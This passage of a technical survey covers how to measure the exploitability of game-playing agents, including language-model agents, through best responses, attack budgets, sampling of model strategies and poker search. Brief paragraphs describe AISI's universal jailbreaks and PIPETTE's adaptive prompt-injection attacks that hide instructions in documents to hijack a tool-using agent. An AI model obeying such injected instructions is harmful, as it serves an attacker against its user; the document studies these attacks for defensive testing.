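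Foster also estimated how much an opponent that knew the exact probabilities for each prompt could have gained. The bounds were 8.7% to 18.8% against Nemotron and 0% to 14.3% against Haiku. Haiku may therefore be unexploitable in this game, or a better-informed opponent may have been able to gain up to 14% more where the fitted opponent failed.

None of the opponents in the table knows the target's random draws in advance. A mixed strategy protects a player only while those draws stay secret. An equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors is safe from an opponent who has read its strategy, but anyone who could reproduce its random number generator would win every round. A model run at a temperature of zero has little randomness, so an opponent with the model and the prompt can usually predict its next move by running a copy.

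The cautious choice is to assume that the opponent knows everything except private facts and random draws. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on defending agents that use tools, comes close to this by assuming that the attacker knows the agent's architecture, the format of its inputs and the defence mechanism. This assumption gives the developer no credit for secrecy, even though secrecy makes attacks somewhat harder. A tester with enough resources could estimate how much secrecy helps by running the search with and without the extra knowledge and measuring the gap between the results.

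### Targets that an opponent can lead

Because the conversation goes into the target's prompt, the target's move in the tenth round depends on the opponent's moves in the first nine. An opponent can therefore give up points early to change how the target behaves later. For example, suppose the target plays tit-for-tat. Defecting scores highest in any single round, so an opponent that looks only one round ahead defects every time and earns 14 points. An opponent that cooperates for nine rounds, giving up 2 points in each, and then defects in the tenth earns 32.

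*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much an opponent can gain by steering a target that learns from experience. In the long run, a *no-regret* learner does about as well as the best single action would have done against the opponent's actual play. Many standard no-regret algorithms are also *mean-based*, meaning they nearly always play the action with the best total payoff so far. In the game below, adapted from an example in the paper, the opponent picks the row and the target picks the column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and then the target's.

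| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the target plays Right, which would give the opponent a payoff of 2. But a target that expects Bottom will choose Middle. If the opponent announces a fixed mixture of rows and the target responds as well as it can, the opponent can average no more than 0. Economists call this maximum the *Stackelberg value* of the game.

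Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the target always picks the column with the best total so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds. By then Left has a total of 5 points for the target, Right has 0, and Middle would have lost 500. The opponent then plays Bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. Left loses a point a round and falls behind Right within six rounds. Middle gains a point a round, but it starts 500 points down and catches up with Right only as the game ends. The target therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half, and the opponent collects about 990 points, an average of nearly 1 a round instead of 0.

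The target finishes with about 0 points. No single column would have earned it more over the whole game, so it has no regret by the usual standard, even though switching to Middle halfway through would have earned it about 500.

Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an opponent can always get close to the Stackelberg value per round against a no-regret learner. They also found that the opponent can't get more than that in the long run if the game is zero-sum, the learner has only two actions, or the learner has no *swap regret*, meaning it wouldn't have gained by switching to another action every time it played a given one. The target in the example has high swap regret, since playing Middle wherever it played Right would have earned it nearly 500 more points.

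Working out the best way to lead a target can be very hard, even for an opponent that knows both players' payoffs and the target's exact learning rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves this for mean-based learners with a fixed, known rule. In general-sum games, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof constructs games in which finding a plan that close to the best would also solve a notoriously hard problem about networks.

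This difficulty largely disappears in zero-sum games. An opponent that plays the best reply to the target's current mixture in each round earns within the target's total regret of what the best possible plan would earn. A tester who computes the best reply round by round may therefore do well in poker but miss most of the damage in a negotiation. The hardness result concerns worst-case games, so planning against a particular negotiator may be much easier. Nobody has shown that language model agents have the no-regret property in general, so testers can't assume that the limits Deng and colleagues proved for no-regret learners apply to these agents.

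A tester usually doesn't know how the target adapts and has to find out by trial and error. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that trial and error can fail badly when the other side remembers everything. Suppose the other side decides, based on the player's first move, whether to punish the player in every later round. A player that opens with the wrong move then loses for the rest of the game, whatever it learns along the way. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because ordinary regret takes the punishment as given and measures only how much better another action would have done under it.

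Arora and colleagues defined *policy regret*, which compares a player's result with what it would have got by playing differently from the start, allowing for how the opponent would have reacted. They proved that no player can keep its average policy regret close to zero against every opponent with unlimited memory. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, a player can keep the average close to zero by repeating one action until the opponent's memory contains nothing else, recording the result, and then trying another. With a few actions, total policy regret over T rounds grows only as fast as T^(2/3).

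In this comparison, the tester's opponent is the player, and the target is the side with the memory. A suspicious opening message might well sour a whole negotiation. But unlike the players in the theorem, the tester can abandon the conversation and start a new one with the target's memory wiped. Each complete conversation then counts as one trial, and the tester searches for the best plan for a whole conversation. This doesn't work for an agent that keeps notes between sessions, unless the tester can restore a saved copy of it. A real attacker usually can't do that, so testers who use saved copies should say so.

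The theory has improved since 2012. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives an algorithm for games with hidden information whose total policy regret grows roughly as √T, and extends it to opponents whose memory fades steadily instead of stopping at a fixed point. However, the guarantee weakens as the range of possible games and reactions grows. For agents that converse freely, that range is probably far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

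### Several opponents at once

Von Neumann's theorem applies to two-player games. With three players, an equilibrium strategy may no longer protect the player who uses it, even if the payoffs always add up to zero.

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, it pays each of them 1 point. If all three match, nobody pays. When everyone flips a fair coin, each player averages 0 points and can't gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two players agree to show the same side as each other every round, the target, still flipping its coin, differs from them half the time. It pays 2 points each time it differs, so it loses an average of 1 point a round.

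Whether the target's exploitability is 1 depends on what it could have done instead. If the two colluders follow a shared secret random sequence, no strategy lets the target lose less than 1 point a round on average. It is cleanest to treat the colluders as a single opponent. The game then has two sides again, and its value to the target is −1. The coin-flipping target never averages less than that, so its exploitability is zero.

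The answer also depends on how the colluders coordinate. If they have no shared secret and agree to show heads every time, a target that notices can show heads too and lose nothing. At a ten-seat poker table, partners who can tell each other their cards have an advantage over partners who could only plan before the game. A tester who allows collusion therefore has to state how many opponents are working together and what they can tell each other. In an online market, one person may also be running several accounts that look like rival bidders.

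### When every agent loses to someone

Two players of very different skill can both be maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a player that always resigns. An opponent that knows the line beats the strong player every time, so the two are equally exploitable.

Exploitable agents differ in how much work an attacker must do to beat them. Anybody can beat an agent that always resigns at the first attempt, but finding the only losing line in an otherwise strong agent's play might take millions of games. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring a target's strength by how much training an attacker needs to beat it. Their own attacker took longer to find a winning method when its Go-playing target searched more before each move.

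Cryptographers have long worked this way. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *security strength* in its glossary as a number for the amount of work, counted in operations, needed to break a cryptographic system. An attacker with unlimited time could break many systems in everyday use by trying every key, so a yes-or-no measure would be useless to cryptographers as well.

The safeguards on language models show a similar pattern. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of harmful request that it should refuse. AISI found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. This result doesn't distinguish between the systems, but the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.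 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement, describes the increase as one from minutes to several hours.

One can also hold the success rate fixed and measure the resources needed to reach it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) does this by plotting the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against the computation the defender used to train the model to resist attacks. For a model of a given size, when the defender's computation doubled, the attacker needed more computation, but less than twice as much. The defender did even worse against a kind of attack that was missing from the training. Increasing the model's size helped the defender more than the attacker, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computation than defending.

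Effort is hard to measure, however. It depends on the attacker's skill and tools, so a figure in expert hours will go out of date as attackers get better software. It also depends on luck, since one search may find an exploit in an hour and another may take a week, which is a reason to run several. And the figure covers only the first discovery. Once somebody publishes the losing line in chess, everybody else can play it without having to search for it. The same is true of a trick that works on every copy of a popular agent, at least until the developer fixes it.

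### A definition with a budget

These decisions lead to a working definition that applies to almost any agent. The worst case is the largest loss that any opponent in a stated class can cause, with a stated objective, stated knowledge and a stated budget. The *opponent class* is the set of opponents that the tester allows, including the moves open to them and whether they may collude. The *attack budget* is the number of queries or the amount of computation, time or money that each may spend. In symbols,

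loss(π) = b − min u(π, σ), taken over all opponents σ in C

Here C contains the opponents that meet all the stated conditions, u is the target's expected payoff, and b is a baseline. In a two-player zero-sum game, the natural baseline is the value of the game, v*. With this baseline, the formula gives ordinary exploitability if C contains every possible strategy and the budget is unlimited. In other games, the tester must choose and state a baseline. If the baseline is the 30 points from mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat scores 3 points below it against the opponent that earns the most and 21 points below it against the most harmful one.

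A bigger budget makes the test at least as tough when the opponent is trying to hurt the target, because the opponent can still use the best attack it found with a smaller budget. When the opponent cares only about its own score, a bigger budget can make the test easier. For example, a self-interested opponent that plans one round ahead leaves tit-for-tat with 9 points, while one that plans all ten rounds leaves it with 27. In general-sum games, it is therefore worth reporting the target's result at several budgets.

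People who test the security of agents already specify much of what the opponent can do. In *PIPETTE*, the attacker tries to get the agent to carry out the attacker's task while the agent is doing a harmless task for its user. The paper separates *static attacks*, which the attacker fixes in advance, from *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker improves by watching how the agent responds. Some adaptive attacks choose from a fixed list of ways to rewrite the attack, while others rewrite it freely over hundreds of queries per task. Free rewriting often succeeds more, so the same agent can look more or less safe depending on which kind the tester allows. Deciding whether the attacker may hide instructions in a document is also part of defining the opponent class.

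For the purchasing agent with the secret $500 limit, a complete statement might be as follows. The opponent is a single seller who can send up to ten messages of 200 words each and wants to maximise its profit. It knows the model and the whole prompt except the limit, which changes with every conversation. It gets 1,000 practice conversations, and the tester wipes the agent's memory after each one. The baseline is the average price an ordinary seller gets. If the best seller the tester can find gets $30 more than that, the agent's worst-case loss against this class is at least $30, sampling error aside. A seller who forges a rival's quote or bids from a second account falls outside the class and might get more.

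## Sampling the strategy by repeated queries

A tester who can't read an agent's strategy can estimate it by giving the agent the same decision many times and counting the answers. If the agent picks rock in 50 of 100 separate conversations, it plays rock about half the time in that situation. With estimates like this for every situation in a small game, finding the best response is ordinary arithmetic, as it was for the rock-heavy player. The method goes like this:

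1. Fix the whole target, down to the model version and the limit on the length of replies.
2. Open a new conversation and present one information state, with whatever history led to it.
3. Record the action, discard the conversation and repeat. The share of replies that choose an action is the estimate of its probability.
4. Change details that don't affect the game, such as the names of the actions and the order in which the prompt lists them, and collect a separate set of answers for each wording.
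5. Repeat all this for every other information state the agent could face.

The third step needs a rule for replies that contain no legal action. Foster discarded replies that broke the required format or exceeded the length limit, and drew replacements. When Foster first gave Nemotron a random-number tool, only 85.5% of its first 3,024 decisions were valid. Drawing replacements makes sense in a study of how models choose, but an agent in use may get no second try, so its tester should count the software's default move instead.

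### How many queries it takes

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of replies. For an action that the agent chooses about half the time, the 95% margin is about ±31 percentage points after 10 replies, ±15 after 40 and ±4.5 after 480. Rare actions are easy to miss. An agent that makes a blunder 1% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of not making it in 40 replies.

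A game with a single decision takes few queries to sample. Covering the 936 information states of Leduc hold'em with 40 replies to each of 12 wordings would take about 450,000 queries, which is a large but feasible number. The number of information states grows faster in repeated games, because each state includes the record of earlier rounds. Rock-paper-scissors has 9⁹, or about 387 million, possible records before the tenth round. For full two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, collecting one reply at each decision point would take about 10,000 years at 1,000 replies a second.

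Testers can save queries by sampling only the situations that come up against a particular opponent. This gives a good estimate of how the agent does against that opponent, but doesn't show how it would play in situations that only other opponents would create.

### Reading the probabilities directly

When a model answers without reasoning, a tester who has the weights can run the model once and add up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each action, instead of counting actions across hundreds of replies.

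West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, used this method to build a rock-paper-scissors opponent for language models. Before each round, the opponent read the model's probabilities for the three moves and played the move that beat the most likely one. They tested the *base* form of Llama 3.1, which is trained only to continue text, and four *aligned* versions, which are trained further to follow instructions. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds, with the record of the current game in its prompt.

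| Model (70 billion parameters) | Won | Tied | Lost | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.4% | 16.2% | 49.4% | 0.15 |
| Tulu, supervised training only | 26.4% | 25.9% | 47.7% | 0.21 |
| Tulu, full training | 22.3% | 21.8% | 55.9% | 0.34 |
| Tulu, preference training | 21.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 0.34 |
| Llama-Instruct | 17.0% | 15.9% | 67.1% | 0.50 |

The last column is a lower bound on exploitability because the opponent looked only one round ahead. The base model also did best among the 8-billion-parameter versions, losing 0.22 on average. All the aligned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which an opponent could also exploit.

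In a hiding game with seven places, an equilibrium player escapes 85.7% of the time. Against a seeker that could read the model's probabilities, the large base model escaped 75.5% of the time and Llama-Instruct 31.0%. The base model won most of its rounds but was still exploitable by about 10 percentage points.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same pattern in simulated survey answers. Instruction-tuned models sampled less faithfully than their base models in every family that allowed a comparison, and the gap widened with each further stage of training. This is a problem for agent builders, since nearly all agents run on instruction-tuned models.

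For agents that reason before they act, the tester has to go back to counting.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Foster's study from November 2026 is a thorough example of the counting method. It uses a version of matching pennies from a 2001 experiment on human subjects by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. The player who wants to match is called Row, and the other is called Column. In each cell of this example, Row's prize comes first:

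| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

At equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because at any other rate Column would earn more from one action than from the other. Column plays Left one time in eight. Row then averages $18.75 from either action, and Column averages $15.

If the $80 prize drops to $40, Column should play Left a quarter of the time, and if it drops to $20, half of the time. Row's strategy should not change. This is counterintuitive because the prize belongs to Row. A player who goes after the bigger prize will play Top too often, and an opponent can exploit this by playing Right. Against a Row player who always chooses Top, Column earns $20 instead of $15, and Row gets $10 instead of $18.75. Foster measured the opponent's gain, which in this game need not equal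 the target's loss.

Foster used three sizes of top prize (two, four and eight times the base prize), three base prizes ($10, $100 and $1,000) and both roles, for a total of 18 decisions. Each decision had 12 wordings, which combined three pairs of letters used to name the actions, two ways of assigning the letters and two listing orders. The prompt described a single meeting with "another participant" and did not mention randomising.

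Three of the six models were open-weight: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Foster collected 40 replies per prompt from each of these, or 8,640 per condition. The other three were commercial: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. To limit costs, Foster collected only 10 replies per prompt from each of them, or 2,160 per condition.

When they reasoned before answering, all six models favored Top, the move that could win Row the large prize. With that prize at eight times the base, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for the people in Goeree and Holt's experiment. The models varied more as Column. Gemini never played Left at either of the two higher prizes. Haiku came closest to equilibrium, playing Left 19.4% of the time where the equilibrium rate was 25%, and 16.7% where it was 12.5%. Statistical tests rejected equilibrium play for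 every model in both roles at both prizes.

The second task had no game. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/3 or 9/10, and the other letter the rest of the time. The model only had to carry out a given mixed strategy, whereas in the first task it could also fail by picking the wrong one.

None of the models could reliably choose letters in the right proportions. After reasoning, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, when about 166 would have been right. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

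*Failure to Mix* had found the same behaviour in eight earlier models, using 100 calls for each probability. A model told to answer "1" 49% of the time nearly always answered "0". Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the provider's maximum made almost no difference.

### When the average looks right

Pooling the replies to all the wordings can easily make an agent look as if it is mixing when it isn't. When Gemma played Row without reasoning, with prizes of $100 and a top prize of $400, it chose Top in 50.0% of its 480 replies, exactly the equilibrium rate. But it chose Top in all 240 replies to prompts that listed Top first, and in none of the 240 replies to prompts that listed it second. A Column player who knew the order could earn $200 every time instead of the equilibrium average of $150.

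With reasoning, as Row in the symmetric version of the game, Gemma always chose the first-listed action, and the other five models chose it in at least 96% of replies. The models' pooled shares were near one half only because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts.

How much this matters depends on who controls the wording. If the developer's software shuffles the list before every decision and keeps the order secret, even an agent that always takes the first option is unpredictable. If the order is fixed, that agent always plays the same action. A tester should estimate the strategy separately for each wording, and average over wordings only if the real agent varies them in the same way and the opponent can't see which one is in use.

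Averages over time can also mislead. In another part of the study, each model made ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities and could see its earlier choices. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models had overall rates between 49% and 55%, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Anyone who knew the last choice could usually guess the next one. The information state should therefore include the record of earlier choices, even though sampling then requires many more queries.

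*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that action frequencies close to equilibrium are not by themselves evidence of safety.

### Why the tester can't just ask

Models often fail to play the strategy they describe, so asking an agent for its strategy is not a reliable way to save queries. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, asked a small open model, Mistral v0.3, for the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies. It correctly answered that heads and tails should be equally likely, but then played heads in 77.9% of 1,000 runs. When the prompt told it to play the equilibrium, the share rose to 81.6%.

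Mistral v0.3 is an old and weak model, but newer models still show this gap even when they reason. Foster read 68 randomly chosen replies from the versions of the game with the two higher prizes. All 28 from Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for a single action. All 20 from Haiku also set about computing the mix and then argued for a single action, though three of them got their own part of the mix wrong or left it unfinished. Some replies chose Right because it had the larger share in the mix, though a larger share only means playing it more often. One of Gemma's replies noted that at equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one."

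Gemini's reasoning had a different flaw. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, so it played Right. Right is the best response to Top, which Gemini itself usually played as Row.

Exploitability depends on what the agent itself does, but a model's description of a distribution can still be useful for other purposes, such as predicting what people do. Jang and colleagues found that asking a model once for the spread of answers people would give to a survey question produced less than half the error of asking it to answer many times in different personas.

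Looking inside the model doesn't settle the matter either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared, for each model, what its internal activity implies about the opponent, what it says about the opponent, and what it plays. The experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, mainly in repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed mixed strategy.

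To measure the first of the three, Sobotka and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that takes the numbers inside the model just before it answers and predicts the hidden fact, such as how often the opponent plays A. They call the probe's output the model's *internal belief*. This output was more accurate than the model's verbal answer in four of five comparisons across three kinds of game. The exception was guessing a secret word, where they had to use a cruder probe.

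They then calculated the best action given the model's internal belief and compared that action's payoff with what the model earned. The calculated action did better in about 95% of the two-action games. Llama's own play captured 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and acting on its internal belief would have captured nearly all of the rest.

Part of the loss came from the models' bias toward the label A. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was called B. Swapping the names showed that the bias depended on the letter and not the position in the list. An opponent can exploit this bias without knowing anything about the model's beliefs.

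Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices a good deal but did not reliably raise their payoffs. The models may hold an accurate belief and fail to use it, or their choices may depend on a broader set of internal signals, of which the probe picks up only one. In either case, testers still need to sample the models' actions, because neither the stated belief nor the decoded one predicts them well enough.

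The gap is smaller in newer commercial models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly closed in two-action games but reopened in three-action games, though this comparison could only use the model's stated beliefs.

### Giving the agent random numbers

The most obvious remedy is to let the agent call a tool that returns a random number. To choose an action with probability 1/3, the agent requests a number between 0 and 1 and picks that action if the number is below 1/3. Foster gave all six models such a tool and made its use optional.

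With the tool, the average error in carrying out a stated probability fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 0.9 and 3.0, about what chance alone would produce. The game was harder because the model also had to decide to randomise and find the right probabilities. Foster fitted the opponent to half of the replies and scored it on the other half, because scoring it on the replies used to fit it would exaggerate the gain.

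| Model | Decisions that used the tool (two higher prizes) | Opponent's gain over equilibrium, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool available (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
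| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |

The opponent still gained about 4% to 14% against four of the models. It made no detectable gain against Haiku or Luna, but the estimate for Luna is almost the same as for Qwen. Luna's result is less precise because Luna gave 10 replies to each prompt, while Qwen gave 40. Five replies are also very few from which to pick the opponent's best action.

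Gemma and Nemotron failed for different reasons. Gemma used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but hardly ever when Row had a bigger prize. Nemotron used it nearly every time but mixed in the wrong proportions. As Column facing the largest prize, it played Left in 30.6% of replies instead of 12.5%. A Row player who always chose Top would then earn about two-thirds more than at equilibrium, and this case accounts for most of Nemotron's 13.7% average.

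Foster's results suggest that a developer who already knows the right probabilities can simply write them into the prompt and supply the tool. For most jobs nobody knows the probabilities, so the agent has to find the mix itself.

In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) gave five models a randomly chosen move each round, which they could use or ignore. In the game, two players each race seven horses of different speeds, entering one per round, and choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. The weaker models ignored the random move under every prompt. The stronger ones used it more when they were told that random play was the equilibrium.

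Against weaker opponents, though, the stronger models stopped randomizing their moves and exploited their opponents' habits, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the details are uncertain.

Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for a tool. Foster found that the added randomness pushed choice frequencies towards one half, whatever the equilibrium was. At the highest temperature that still gave usable replies, Qwen played Left as Column about 54% of the time, while the equilibrium frequency was 12.5%.

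### Making randomness out of text

An agent without tools can produce its own random number. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instruct the model to write a random string and then turn it into a choice. The models worked out for themselves how to convert the string. A common method is to add up the numerical codes of the characters and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For the string "k7Qz", the codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which might stand for scissors.

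This works even if the characters aren't very random, because each one scrambles the total a little more. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound for characters chosen independently. With M options, the distance between the resulting probabilities and equal probabilities is at most

½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

Here n is the length of the string, and dᵢ measures how far the possible remainders from character i are from being equally likely (0 means they are equally likely). Suppose there are three options and each character leaves one remainder 53% of the time instead of 33%. Then every dᵢ is 0.2, and each character multiplies the bound by 0.4. After ten characters, the bound is below 0.0001. A language model's characters are not independent, but a second theorem covers some kinds of dependence, using a more elaborate way of scrambling the string.

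In tests with stated probabilities, the method cut DeepSeek-R1's error by 87% to 98%, making it nearly as accurate as an ordinary random number generator. Giving the model 50 paraphrases of the prompt with shuffled options worked well when the options were supposed to be equally likely, but less well when they weren't. That fits Foster's results, since if a model tends to pick the first of two options, shuffling them can make it pick each one half the time, but can't make it pick one of them an eighth of the time.

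Misaki and Akiba also had the model play 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns in an opponent's moves. Only the programs had access to the record of play, which they received in full. With the random string, the model's average score was close to zero. It scored lower with a plain instruction to choose at random, and it lost consistently when left to choose freely.

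This is encouraging, but 100 games are too few to reveal a small bias. A player who picks rock 36% of the time and the other moves 32% each loses an average of 4 points per match to a best response, while luck alone typically moves the score by about 8 points. The programs also had to learn each habit during the match, whereas a tester could sample the model's moves thousands of times beforehand.

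An attacker could look for weak points in the method. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. Some models use only the string's first character, which may nearly always be the same. At a temperature of zero, the string gives little protection because an opponent with a copy of the model could usually reproduce it.

### Loops around the model

Random numbers and random strings only help an agent carry out a mixed strategy it already has. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tried to help the agent find one, using ordinary software that queries the model repeatedly and simulates the game between queries. The idea comes from *level-k* models of human reasoning, in which a level-0 player acts without thinking about the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, and so on.

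The software first asks for a move many times and records the frequencies, which gives the level-0 strategy. It then tells the model what the opponent is likely to play, asks for responses and uses the results to build the next level. Kempinski and colleagues compared three versions:

- The first responds only to the previous level.
- The second responds to an even mixture of all earlier levels, which resembles a classic algorithm called *fictitious play*.
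- The third keeps a growing list of moves, calculates the equilibrium of the game restricted to that list, and asks the model for a response to add to it.

They tested these on Llama-2-70B in several games, including Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their troops among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields takes 1 point from the other. The first version cycled between strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Its exploitability in Blotto was 1, the worst possible. The second version's exploitability fell to 0.22 and the third's to 0.27.

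Neither the second version nor the third was better in every game. In an auction where every bidder pays, the third reached 0.059 while the second stayed at 0.63. In a game about ordering tennis players, the second did much better, with 0.09 against the third's 0.6.

Asking the model once for each move, with no loop, already gave fairly low exploitability in Blotto, even though the model's strategy wasn't good. The model spread its choices almost evenly over all 45 possible ways to divide the troops, and slightly favoured some terrible ones, including divisions that left two battlefields empty and could never win. It was hard to exploit because it was erratic, much as the base models in West and Potts' experiment were.

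Llama-2-70B is several generations old, and a current model would probably suggest better responses. Whichever model is used, though, the loop moves the strategy out of it and into ordinary software. That software can draw from the final mixture with a proper random number generator, and a tester can read the probabilities without querying the model, much as with an agent whose strategy is written in code. However, the developer has to supply a list of legal moves and a program that scores every outcome, and neither exists for a negotiator that writes its own messages.

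## Finding a best response by search

A tester who knows the target's action probabilities in every situation can treat the target's moves as random events with known odds, like the shuffle of a deck. Only the opponent then has decisions to make, and its best response is the plan that earns the most on average. In a small game, ordinary code can find that plan exactly. In a larger one, the tester has to use a search that examines part of the game and estimates the rest.

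### Working backward through the game

The exact method starts from the opponent's last possible decisions and works back to its first. At each decision, it calculates how likely each of the target's possible hidden hands is, given how the target has played so far, and keeps the action with the highest average payoff. It then uses those payoffs to evaluate earlier decisions. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that one backward pass is enough against a fixed strategy, whereas standard methods for solving a game must repeat their calculations many times.

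In the simplified last betting round described earlier, the pot is 1 unit, and the target is equally likely to hold a winning hand or a worthless one. Suppose it bets every winning hand and bluffs with a quarter of the worthless ones. It then bets a winning hand in 50% of rounds and a worthless one in 12.5%, so 80% of its bets come from winning hands. The opponent can't tell which kind of hand it faces, so it has to respond to both in the same way. Calling wins 2 units 20% of the time and loses 1 unit 80% of the time, for an average loss of 0.4, so the best response is to fold. The target then averages 0.625 units instead of the 0.75 it could have secured, so its exploitability is 0.125.

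The same method works on a neural network that has no written table. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries its trained network at every information state of the game, stores the probabilities and computes each player's best response from them. *NashPG* (2025) does this for Kuhn and Leduc poker, but trains an opponent instead when the game is too large.

Timbers and colleagues report that the calculation takes about 30 microseconds for Leduc once the table exists. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports roughly 30 to 90 seconds for versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 3×3 as the largest board on which it could evaluate its version of hidden-move Hex exactly. The calculation is barely feasible for two-player hold'em with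 fixed bet sizes, and no-limit hold'em is far too large for it.

For a language model target, the limit comes much sooner, because collecting the probabilities takes far more computation than the arithmetic. Liar's Dice with one die per player has 24,576 information states. Sampling 40 replies for each would take almost a million queries for just one prompt wording.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheaper method for no-limit hold'em called *local best response*, or LBR. It is an attacking program that plays ordinary hands against the target and, at each decision, does the following:

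1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the target could hold as equally likely. A deck contains 1,326 such pairs, or 1,225 without the attacker's own two cards.
2. After each action by the target, it multiplies the probability of every pair by the probability that the target would have taken that action with it. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance of winning if nobody bets again, by dealing out every possible set of remaining public cards.
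4. For each bet on a fixed list, it works out which hands the target would fold, and recalculates its chance of winning against the rest.
5. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, or folds if no value is above zero.

The estimated value of a bet is

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

Here P is the pot, f is the probability that the target folds, and w is the attacker's chance of winning if the target doesn't fold. The attacker must pay c to call, and a is the amount it adds beyond the call. Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the attacker's hand would win 30% of the time. Checking is then worth 3 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the target fold 60% of the time, and the attacker wins only 15% of the time when called, the bet is worth 6 − 2.2 = 3.8 big blinds. The attacker bluffs because this target folds too often, which makes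 betting worth more than checking.

LBR crudely assumes that nobody bets again, but it still plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, like any other match result.

LBR can win much less than a true best response. Against a player that always calls, the best response is to wait for the last card and then bet everything with any hand that is more likely than not to be winning. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this earns about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even if more cards are to come, and won only 34 big blinds a hand. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

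### How exploitable the best poker programs were

Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against four programs that had played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the ones that placed second and third in 2016. They also tested a large program of a different design. The table shows LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. For comparison, a player that folds every hand loses 750.

| Target | LBR could only fold or call | Four actions, last two rounds only | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 56 bet sizes, all rounds |
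|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 | 619 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 574 |
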